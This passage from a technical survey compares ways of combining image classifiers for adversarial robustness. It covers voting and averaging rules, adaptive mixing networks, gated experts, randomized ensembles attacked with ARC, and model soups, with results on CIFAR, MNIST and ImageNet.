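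How they trained the members mattered far more than how they combined them. Their diversity training adds two penalties to the loss, one for members whose gradients line up and one for small margins. A theorem about weighted ensembles motivates both. Let M be the weighted average of the members' leads for the correct class over some other class, and let G be the length of the weighted average of those leads' gradients. If the gradient of each class's probability changes by at most β per unit of distance, no ℓ2 perturbation of size r can put that other class ahead as long as

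G ≤ M/r − βr

Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, which reduces G, and larger margins increase M. For linear models, β is zero and the safe radius is M/G. This is the same effect as with the two weight vectors at right angles. For models smoothed with noise σ, the theorem uses β = 2/σ². Since M can't exceed 1, the condition can't guarantee a radius above about 0.71σ. The larger radii in the table come from the ordinary smoothing formula, so the theorem is more useful as a guide to training.

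In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues predict that the max-margin rule does better when attacks transfer easily between members, and the weighted rule when they don't. This makes some sense, because if an attack fools nearly every member, following a confident one that disagrees with the rest may be the only way to be right. If the attack fools only one member, that member may be the most confident, which the max-margin rule would then follow. The two rules almost tied on their networks, so the results provide little evidence for or against the prediction.

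Sadig and colleagues compared three rules on ensembles of five smoothed networks. One was a majority vote. Their robust weighting averages probabilities and weights each network by its certified accuracy on a separate set of pictures. Their geometric median picks the set of probabilities q that minimises the total distance to the members' outputs:

‖q − p(1)‖₂ + … + ‖q − p(N)‖₂

An ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances, which gives outliers more influence than the geometric median does. When two of three members have identical outputs, the geometric median is their shared output, however extreme the third is. It therefore matches the vote in all three cases of the worked example, giving the right answer in the first two and the wrong answer in the third.

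Sadig and colleagues conclude that no rule is best everywhere. They recommend the geometric median when the networks are confident and the radius is small, and robust weighting at larger radii. However, their main comparison sets the geometric median on networks trained with equal noise against robust weighting on networks whose noise levels vary by up to half in either direction. Their appendix makes it possible to compare the rules on the same networks. With noise of 1.0, certified accuracy was as follows:

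| Dataset and training | Radius | Majority vote | Robust weighting | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, equal noise | 0.5 | 26% | 26% | 27% |
| | 1.5 | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, varied noise | 0.5 | 26% | 30% | 29% |
| | 1.5 | 12% | 15% | 12% |
| MNIST, equal noise | 0.5 | 70% | 69% | 76% |
| | 1.5 | 30% | 32% | 31% |
| MNIST, varied noise | 0.5 | 73% | 76% | 72% |
| | 1.5 | 32% | 38% | 22% |

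On CIFAR-10, which of the two proposed rules did better depended on how the networks were trained, not on the radius. With equal noise, the geometric median matched or beat robust weighting at every radius and all three noise levels. With varied noise, it never beat robust weighting. One likely reason is that varied noise makes some networks much better than others, so it helps to know which ones to weight more. On MNIST with equal noise, robust weighting overtook the geometric median at a radius of 1.0, which fits the recommendation to switch to it at larger radii.

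The ranking changes again on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. With equal noise of 0.125, the plain majority vote had the highest certified accuracy of the three at every radius up to 0.4, except for a tie at 0.3. With varied noise, robust weighting was usually ahead. Many of these differences are only a point or two, and the results don't show how much they would vary between training runs.

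The geometric median rows may also show results for a different rule. In their discussion of computing requirements, Sadig and colleagues describe the geometric median as averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. That would pick the same class as averaging logits, the rule that a single extreme member can most easily overturn.

### Choosing a rule for a given ensemble

With one clean-trained model and one robust model, a vote can't settle disagreements because every one is a tie. Averaging their probabilities is better supported, preferably with the robust model's confidence adjusted as in MixedNUTS. With one clean-trained model and two robust ones, voting protects better against attacks, while averaging corrects more mistakes on clean images, so the choice depends on how common attacks are.

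When robust models are trained in different ways, one may have much larger logits than the others. Voting and probability averaging both limit its influence, but nobody seems to have compared the two on such an ensemble with equally strong attacks. For several copies of one robust model, averaging seems to work better than voting, judging by the three TRADES networks. They probably fail in similar ways and often by small margins, so a vote would discard useful information about confidence.

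Weakly adapted models under a strong perturbation are the hardest case. Saligrama and Leclerc's networks trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.22 each had about 59% accuracy under an attack of 0.5. If five of them failed independently at that rate, their majority vote would be right on 67% of pictures. If one of the five were instead a clean-trained model that the attack always fools, three of the other four would have to be right. That would happen on only 46% of pictures, which is worse than the 59% from a single weakly adapted model.

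Averaging could do better or worse than voting, depending on the margins. If the four weakly adapted models have high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, their average margin can stay above the 0.25 needed to outweigh one clean-trained model in five, even on some pictures where two of the four are wrong. If strong perturbations leave their confidence low on every picture, the average will fail on pictures where the vote would have been right. Saligrama and Leclerc published accuracies but no margins, so their results can't show which happens.

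## Is there something better than a fixed average of outputs?

The combining rules compared so far keep each member's weight the same for every picture and run every member. Other methods drop one or both of these features by using a network to set the weights for each picture, drawing one member at random, or averaging the members' parameters so that only one network has to run.

### Weights that depend on the picture

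Ideally, the clean-trained model would have nearly all the weight on ordinary pictures and almost none on attacked ones. A fixed clean share is a compromise. In adaptive smoothing, Bai and colleagues replace the fixed robust weight w with a function of the picture x:

P_i(x) = (1 − w(x)) · p_i(clean) + w(x) · p_i(robust)

A further neural network, the mixing network, computes w(x).

Bai and colleagues prove that there is a weighting function w(x) that makes the mixture right whenever either model is. They assume that no picture lies within ε_test of two pictures with different labels, so every perturbed picture has only one correct label. The function is 0 wherever the clean-trained model is right and 1 everywhere else. The resulting mixture has at least the clean accuracy of the clean-trained model and at least the robust accuracy of the robust one.

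The proof doesn't help anyone find this function, because the function depends on whether the clean-trained model is right about a picture, and checking that requires the correct label. Under the same assumption, a perfect classifier also exists. It gives every picture within ε_test of a test picture the same label as that test picture, but nobody knows how to train it either.

The real mixing network is a modified ResNet-18. It reads features from two layers of each classifier and returns w(x), a number between 0 and 1. Both classifiers stay fixed while it trains. Its task is similar to detecting attacked pictures, and its design comes from an earlier detector by Metzen and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner had brought that detector's success rate close to zero by attacking it and the classifier together. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the mixing network on stronger and more varied attacks,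 including some designed to lower w(x).

Training only on the mixture's own loss doesn't work well, because the robust model is much more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones. Under ten steps of PGD, one of Bai and colleagues' robust networks was right on 93% of training pictures but only 46% of test pictures. During training, the mixing network would therefore rarely see an attack that fools the robust model but not the clean-trained one. Bai and colleagues added a loss term that directly trains the mixing network which model to prefer for each kind of input.

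On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 85.21% and accuracy under AutoAttack (ℓ∞, 8/255) was 38.72%. The same group's MixedNUTS keeps the weights fixed and reshapes the robust model's confidence instead. The table compares the two methods. Brackets show the change from each mixture's own robust member.

| Benchmark | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing network | 95.23% (+2.0) | 68.06% (−2.6) |
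| | MixedNUTS | 95.19% (+1.9) | 69.71% (−1.4) |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixing network | 85.21% (+10) | 38.72% (−4) |
| | MixedNUTS | 83.08% (+7.9) | 41.80% (−0.9) |

On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS gets the same clean accuracy with about half the loss of robustness. On CIFAR-100, the mixing network is two points better than MixedNUTS on clean pictures and three points worse under attack, so its overall accuracy is higher if fewer than about 41% of pictures are attacked. That advantage may come only from a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness. The version of MixedNUTS that Bai and colleagues tuned on 100 pictures had 85.1% clean accuracy and 39.5% under attack, practically the same as the mixing network.

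With a fixed average of probabilities, the clean-trained model already determines the prediction only when the robust model's confidence is low, which makes this less surprising. To do better, a mixing network has to learn something beyond the robust model's confidence, and these results give little sign that it does.

### The mixing network as a target

When the clean share is fixed, an attacker can target only the classifiers, but a mixing network can be attacked as well. If a perturbation brings w(x), the weight on the adversarially trained model, close to zero, the mixture becomes nearly the same as the clean-trained model, which can be fooled with only a small part of the perturbation budget.

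Bai and colleagues measured how much this matters by training a version of the mixing network against each of three attacks of increasing strength. The weakest was 20 steps of PGD that followed the gradients of both classifiers but not those of the mixing network. The second also followed the mixing network's gradients, and the strongest used AutoAttack's two PGD-based components. They tested each version against these attacks, using all four AutoAttack components instead of two, and against a version of AutoAttack with an extra loss that pushes w(x) down. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, where the robust model alone has 69.17% accuracy on clean inputs, 40.86% under PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack.

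| Attack used in training | Clean | PGD without the mixing network's gradient | PGD with all gradients | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without the mixing network's gradient | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD with all gradients | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack components | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

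An evaluation that ignored the mixing network's gradient would have found almost no loss of robustness in the top row, with the mixture seeming to keep 40% accuracy under attack while gaining nearly 15 points on clean pictures. When the attack uses that gradient, accuracy under attack falls by nearly ten points. AutoAttack lowers it by another seven, to well below the robust model's 36.98%.

Training against AutoAttack recovers most of the loss. The mixture in the bottom row gains 11.7 points on clean pictures and loses 4.0 under AutoAttack. In a similar experiment with smaller networks on CIFAR-10, the gain was only 6.6 points on clean pictures and the loss was 10.3 under AutoAttack.

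The mixing network is less robust to attacks stronger than those it was trained against, so an attack stronger than AutoAttack might lower these figures again. The extra loss hardly changed the results, which is mildly reassuring. But the mixing network ends in a sigmoid function, which can saturate like a softmax. When w(x) is 0.9999, a small change in the sigmoid's input changes w(x) by only about a ten-thousandth as much, and an attack may find no direction that lowers w(x). Bai and colleagues checked their strongest mixtures for gradient masking with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points after the other attacks had finished.

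The designer can keep the guarantee from the mixing lemma by setting a minimum for w(x). If the minimum is 0.8, the mixture keeps every correct answer for which the robust model's margin stays at 0.25 or more, whatever an attacker does to the mixing network. But the clean-trained model then gets at most 20% of the weight, even on clean pictures, so it can't correct the robust model's confident mistakes.

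### Gates over several experts

A mixture of experts extends the same idea to more members, with a gate that sets their weights. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, combine nine ResNet-18 networks. They first train one on clean images, four on FGSM perturbations of random size (0.01 to 0.09 in the ℓ∞ norm) and four on PGD perturbations with a random number of steps. For each input image, a small gate gives every expert some weight, and the system sums their weighted logits.

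All nine experts and the gate then train together on clean and perturbed pictures. The expert that began with clean pictures therefore becomes robust too, and the finished system has no expert trained only on clean pictures.

Meymani and Razavi-Far computed the attack perturbations through the whole system, including the experts, the gate and the final loss. They report 91.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% under 100-step PGD with three restarts at 8/255, compared with 87.99% and 58.05% for a single adversarially trained ResNet-18.

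However, there are strong signs that the attack was weak. In Meymani and Razavi-Far's tests, an ordinary ResNet-18 with no defence kept 37% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, while Bai and colleagues' clean-trained ResNet-18 kept 0.10% after just 20 steps. Their figures also fail a simple check described earlier, that many steps should do more damage than one. Meymani and Razavi-Far's ResNet-18 trained on PGD perturbations kept 41.46% accuracy under single-step FGSM at 0.03 but 58.26% under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, a slightly larger budget. Perhaps the budget was measured on different scales for the two attacks. Whatever the cause, one can't compare the 64.2% with results from other papers, and the ranking within the paper is uncertain too.

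The comparison also includes Synergy-of-Experts, a 2022 method that uses the output of its most confident member. Meymani and Razavi-Far trained their own version, which had 81.69% clean accuracy and 62.03% accuracy under the same PGD attack with restarts. The rule resembles the max-margin rule and would be an equally poor choice for an ensemble with a clean-trained member, but Synergy-of-Experts uses adversarial training, which may reduce the problem.

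ADVMoE, another gated system in the comparison, lost most of its apparent robustness when the attack ran longer. It runs only some of its experts on each picture. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its accuracy was 42.68% after 50 steps of PGD and about 8% after 100.

### Drawing one member at random

A randomised ensemble draws one member at random for each picture, choosing member n with probability λ_n, and runs only that member. The attacker knows all the members and their probabilities, but not which one will be drawn. If the worst perturbation of a picture fools members with a combined probability of 30%, the ensemble is right 70% of the time on that perturbed picture. An average of the same members would either always be right on it or always be wrong.

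Pinot and colleagues reported in 2020 that choosing at random between two networks was about 15 points more robust than using one adversarially trained network. They attacked the pair with PGD on the average of the two networks' losses. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows why this attack can fail even on the simplest models.

In a simple example, two linear models have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. A picture lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.4 from each model's decision boundary, and an attacker can move it by up to 0.5. Moving it straight towards one boundary fools that model, so the ensemble is wrong half the time. But the average cross-entropy loss is highest halfway between the two directions (0.67, compared with 0.63 for the straight move). An attack that maximises this loss therefore moves the picture only 0.35 towards each boundary and fools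 neither model. The ensemble then appears to be right every time, although its true accuracy under attack on this picture is 50%.

In the same example, fooling both models at once, or the average of their scores, would take a perturbation of about 0.57, which exceeds the attack budget. The plain average therefore withstands every attack within the budget, while choosing a model at random fails half the time.

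An attack called ARC avoids the problem by working on one member at a time. It estimates the direction to that member's nearest decision boundary, adds a step in that direction to the perturbation, and keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. The table shows results for pairs of models trained on CIFAR-10 with Pinot and colleagues' method, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

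| Network | Robust model alone, PGD | Random pair, PGD on average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| Wide ResNet | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Each pair does worse than its robust member alone. The second network was trained only on perturbations computed on the first, so direct attacks on it almost always succeed. The draw picked the robust network about 90% of the time, and 90% of that network's 45.66% accuracy is 41.1%, almost exactly what the ResNet-20 pair scored under ARC. The second network apparently contributed nothing, and it would have been best never to draw it.

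Adding a random start and ten restarts made the faulty attack weaker, which was a warning sign. For the ResNet-20 pair, the measured accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95%. The restarts found perturbations with a higher average loss, but these fooled fewer members.

Very different networks can still make a poor random ensemble. Three networks trained with DVERGE each withstood about 87% of the perturbations computed on the others but almost none of those computed on itself. Choosing among them at random gave 43.36% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD on the average loss, and 14.88% under ARC.

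### When random choice can help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove exactly when a draw between two models beats both of them. Let F_1 and F_2 be the shares of pictures on which the attacker can fool each model. Let D be the share on which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same perturbation. Random choice helps if and only if

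D > |F_1 − F_2|

Even odds are then best, and the ensemble's failure rate is

(F_1 + F_2 − D) / 2

If the condition doesn't hold, the defender should always use the more robust model.

For two models that each fail on 50% of attacked pictures, any D above zero helps. If D is 20%, the failure rate falls to 40%. If the models fail on 50% and 80%, D would have to be above 30% to help.

The condition is nearly impossible to meet if the attacker can always fool the clean-trained model. D would have to exceed the robust model's accuracy under attack, but it can't exceed that model's failure rate. Random choice can therefore help only if the robust model is wrong on more than half of attacked pictures, and even then the ensemble can't be more than 50% accurate under attack. Under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5, Saligrama and Leclerc's clean-trained model fails on almost every picture, and their model trained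 at 0.22 fails on about 41%. The failure rates differ by 59 points and D can't exceed 41%, so choosing randomly between the two models is certain to be less robust than using the model trained at 0.22 alone.

A defender might accept this loss to gain clean accuracy, but the loss can be large. To match MixedNUTS's gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, a random draw between the same two models would have to pick the clean-trained one 49% of the time. Accuracy under attack would then drop from 43% to about 22% if the attacker can fool both models at once on every input where the robust one is vulnerable.

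Larger random ensembles have more potential in theory. Dbouk and Shanbhag sort the members from least to most vulnerable and show that the ensemble's failure rate under attack can't be lower than the smallest value of F_k/k, where F_k is the failure rate of the kth member alone. Three members that an attacker can always fool individually could thus reach 67% robust accuracy together if no perturbation fooled more than one of them. The DVERGE networks reached only 14.88%.

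According to the theory, choosing a model at random also has one advantage over averaging. A randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member, whereas an average can be wrong on a picture that most of its members get right. Choosing at random among models that are about equally robust therefore carries limited risk.

Choosing a model at random does seem to help when all the members are adversarially trained. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, trains the members one after another on perturbations computed against the whole random ensemble. Under the ARC attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, four ResNet-18s trained this way had 52.13% accuracy, compared with 48.72% for one adversarially trained network. Four networks trained separately and drawn at random had 51.43%, so most of the gain didn't require BARRE. All members were trained against the same ℓ∞ threat used in the test,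 so the results don't show whether weakly adapted models would gain as much under a strong perturbation.

These figures assume the attacker gets one try at each picture. If a perturbation fools one member in four, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the system limits repeated attempts.

### Averaging parameters instead of outputs

Averaging the parameters of several networks produces a single network, called a model soup. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, made soups from models with different kinds of robustness.

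They first train one network against ℓ∞ attacks. Then they make copies and fine-tune each for a different purpose, such as robustness to ℓ2 attacks or accuracy on clean pictures. Fine-tuning means continuing the training, usually for a short time. For the ImageNet soups that they tested under attack, it lasted between a third of a pass through the training data and three passes. For a robust and a clean variant, the soup's parameters are

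θ = w · θ(robust) + (1 − w) · θ(clean variant)

Lowering w from 1 to 0 gradually raises clean accuracy and reduces robust accuracy, without further training. Croce and colleagues plot this trade-off for an ImageNet network attacked with 40 steps of APGD at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

The members have to come from the same network because a parameter's effect depends on the rest of its network. Suppose a tiny network has two hidden units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Unit 1 multiplies the input by 1, unit 2 multiplies it by −1, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2, which always equals the input. A second network does the same thing with the two units swapped, so averaging the two networks' outputs changes nothing. But averaging their parameters gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for each one, and the resulting network returns zero for every input. Separately trained networks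 are likely to have their units in different orders, while variants fine-tuned from one network mostly keep its order.

This requirement means a soup can't combine a robust model with a clean-trained network of a different design, such as the highly accurate ones in MixedNUTS, even though those are the most attractive candidates. The soup's clean variant also began as a robust model, so strictly speaking it isn't clean-trained.

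Soups can be more than a compromise between the networks they combine. On CIFAR-10, a soup with 90% of an ℓ∞-robust network and 10% of its ℓ2 variant withstood ℓ∞ attacks better than the original network did. On ImageNet, the best weight on the original was above 1, which moves the parameters away from the ℓ2 variant. A harder test counted an image as a success only if the model withstood ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on it. The best CIFAR-10 soup scored 42.0% on this test, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three attacks together.

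Croce and colleagues also compared soups directly with averages of outputs, using naturally altered pictures instead of attacked ones. For these soups, they fine-tuned the clean variant much longer, for 100 passes through the training data. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and the average over eight test sets, including ImageNet, sketches, and photographs with noise or blur.

| Model | Networks to run | ImageNet | Average of eight sets |
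|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 1 | 82.64% | 55.84% |
| Robust (ℓ∞) | 1 | 76.88% | 56.09% |
| Clean-trained and robust, outputs averaged | 2 | 82.86% | 58.99% |
| Four variants, outputs averaged | 4 | 81.31% | 60.02% |
| Soup of the same four variants | 1 | 82.49% | 59.46% |

The soup nearly matches the average of its four members' outputs and requires running only one network. However, it had a tuning advantage. Croce and colleagues chose its weights using 1,000 labelled pictures from most of the test sets, while the output averages were not tuned this way. When they chose a separate soup for each test set, average accuracy across the test sets rose to 64.24%.

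The best soups for two kinds of image damage, pixelation and JPEG compression, gave less weight to the clean variant as the damage became more severe. The mixing lemma would suggest the same pattern for stronger attacks, although it covers averages of probabilities and doesn't apply to soups. In a soup, the clean variant's parameters affect every layer, so no comparable guarantee limits the harm it can do.

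A soup is easier to test, though, because it is an ordinary network with no combining rule and standard attacks can follow its gradient directly.

### What each method costs to run

An average of the outputs of k equally large models takes k times as much computation per picture as one model. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Method | Networks to run per picture | Networks to store |
|---|---|---|
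| Output average | k | k |
| Adaptive smoothing | 2, plus the mixing network | 2, plus the mixing network |
| Soft-gated mixture of experts | k, plus the gate | k, plus the gate |
| Random choice | 1 | k |
| Weight average | 1 | 1 |

A learned gate saves computation only if it chooses which experts to run before they run. The gate in *Divided We Fall* gives every expert some weight, so all nine have to run, and training the system took about 240 GPU-hours. A rule that follows the most confident member doesn't save computation either, because every member has to run before the most confident one can be identified. Adaptive smoothing's mixing network is small next to the large classifiers in Bai and colleagues' main experiments, so most of the extra computation comes from running a second classifier.

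Choosing a model at random saves the most computation without requiring the models to share a starting point. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with MRBoost, which trains networks for an ordinary output ensemble, on CIFAR-10 using the ARC attack at 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Operations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 80.96% | 48.7% | 1.1 billion |
| Four ResNet-18s, output ensemble | 85.07% | 52.15% | 4.4 billion |
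| Four ResNet-18s, random choice | 83.54% | 52.13% | 1.1 billion |
| Four MobileNets, random choice | 79.54% | 49.38% | 0.3 billion |

Choosing one of four ResNet-18s at random is as accurate under attack as the output ensemble of all four and takes a quarter of the computation, but it is 1.5 points less accurate on clean pictures. Choosing at random among four small MobileNets is about as robust as using one ResNet-18 and needs less than a third of the operations. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that one larger adversarially trained network can match the output ensemble's robustness with the same computation, much as Grefenstette and colleagues had found with their averaged pair.
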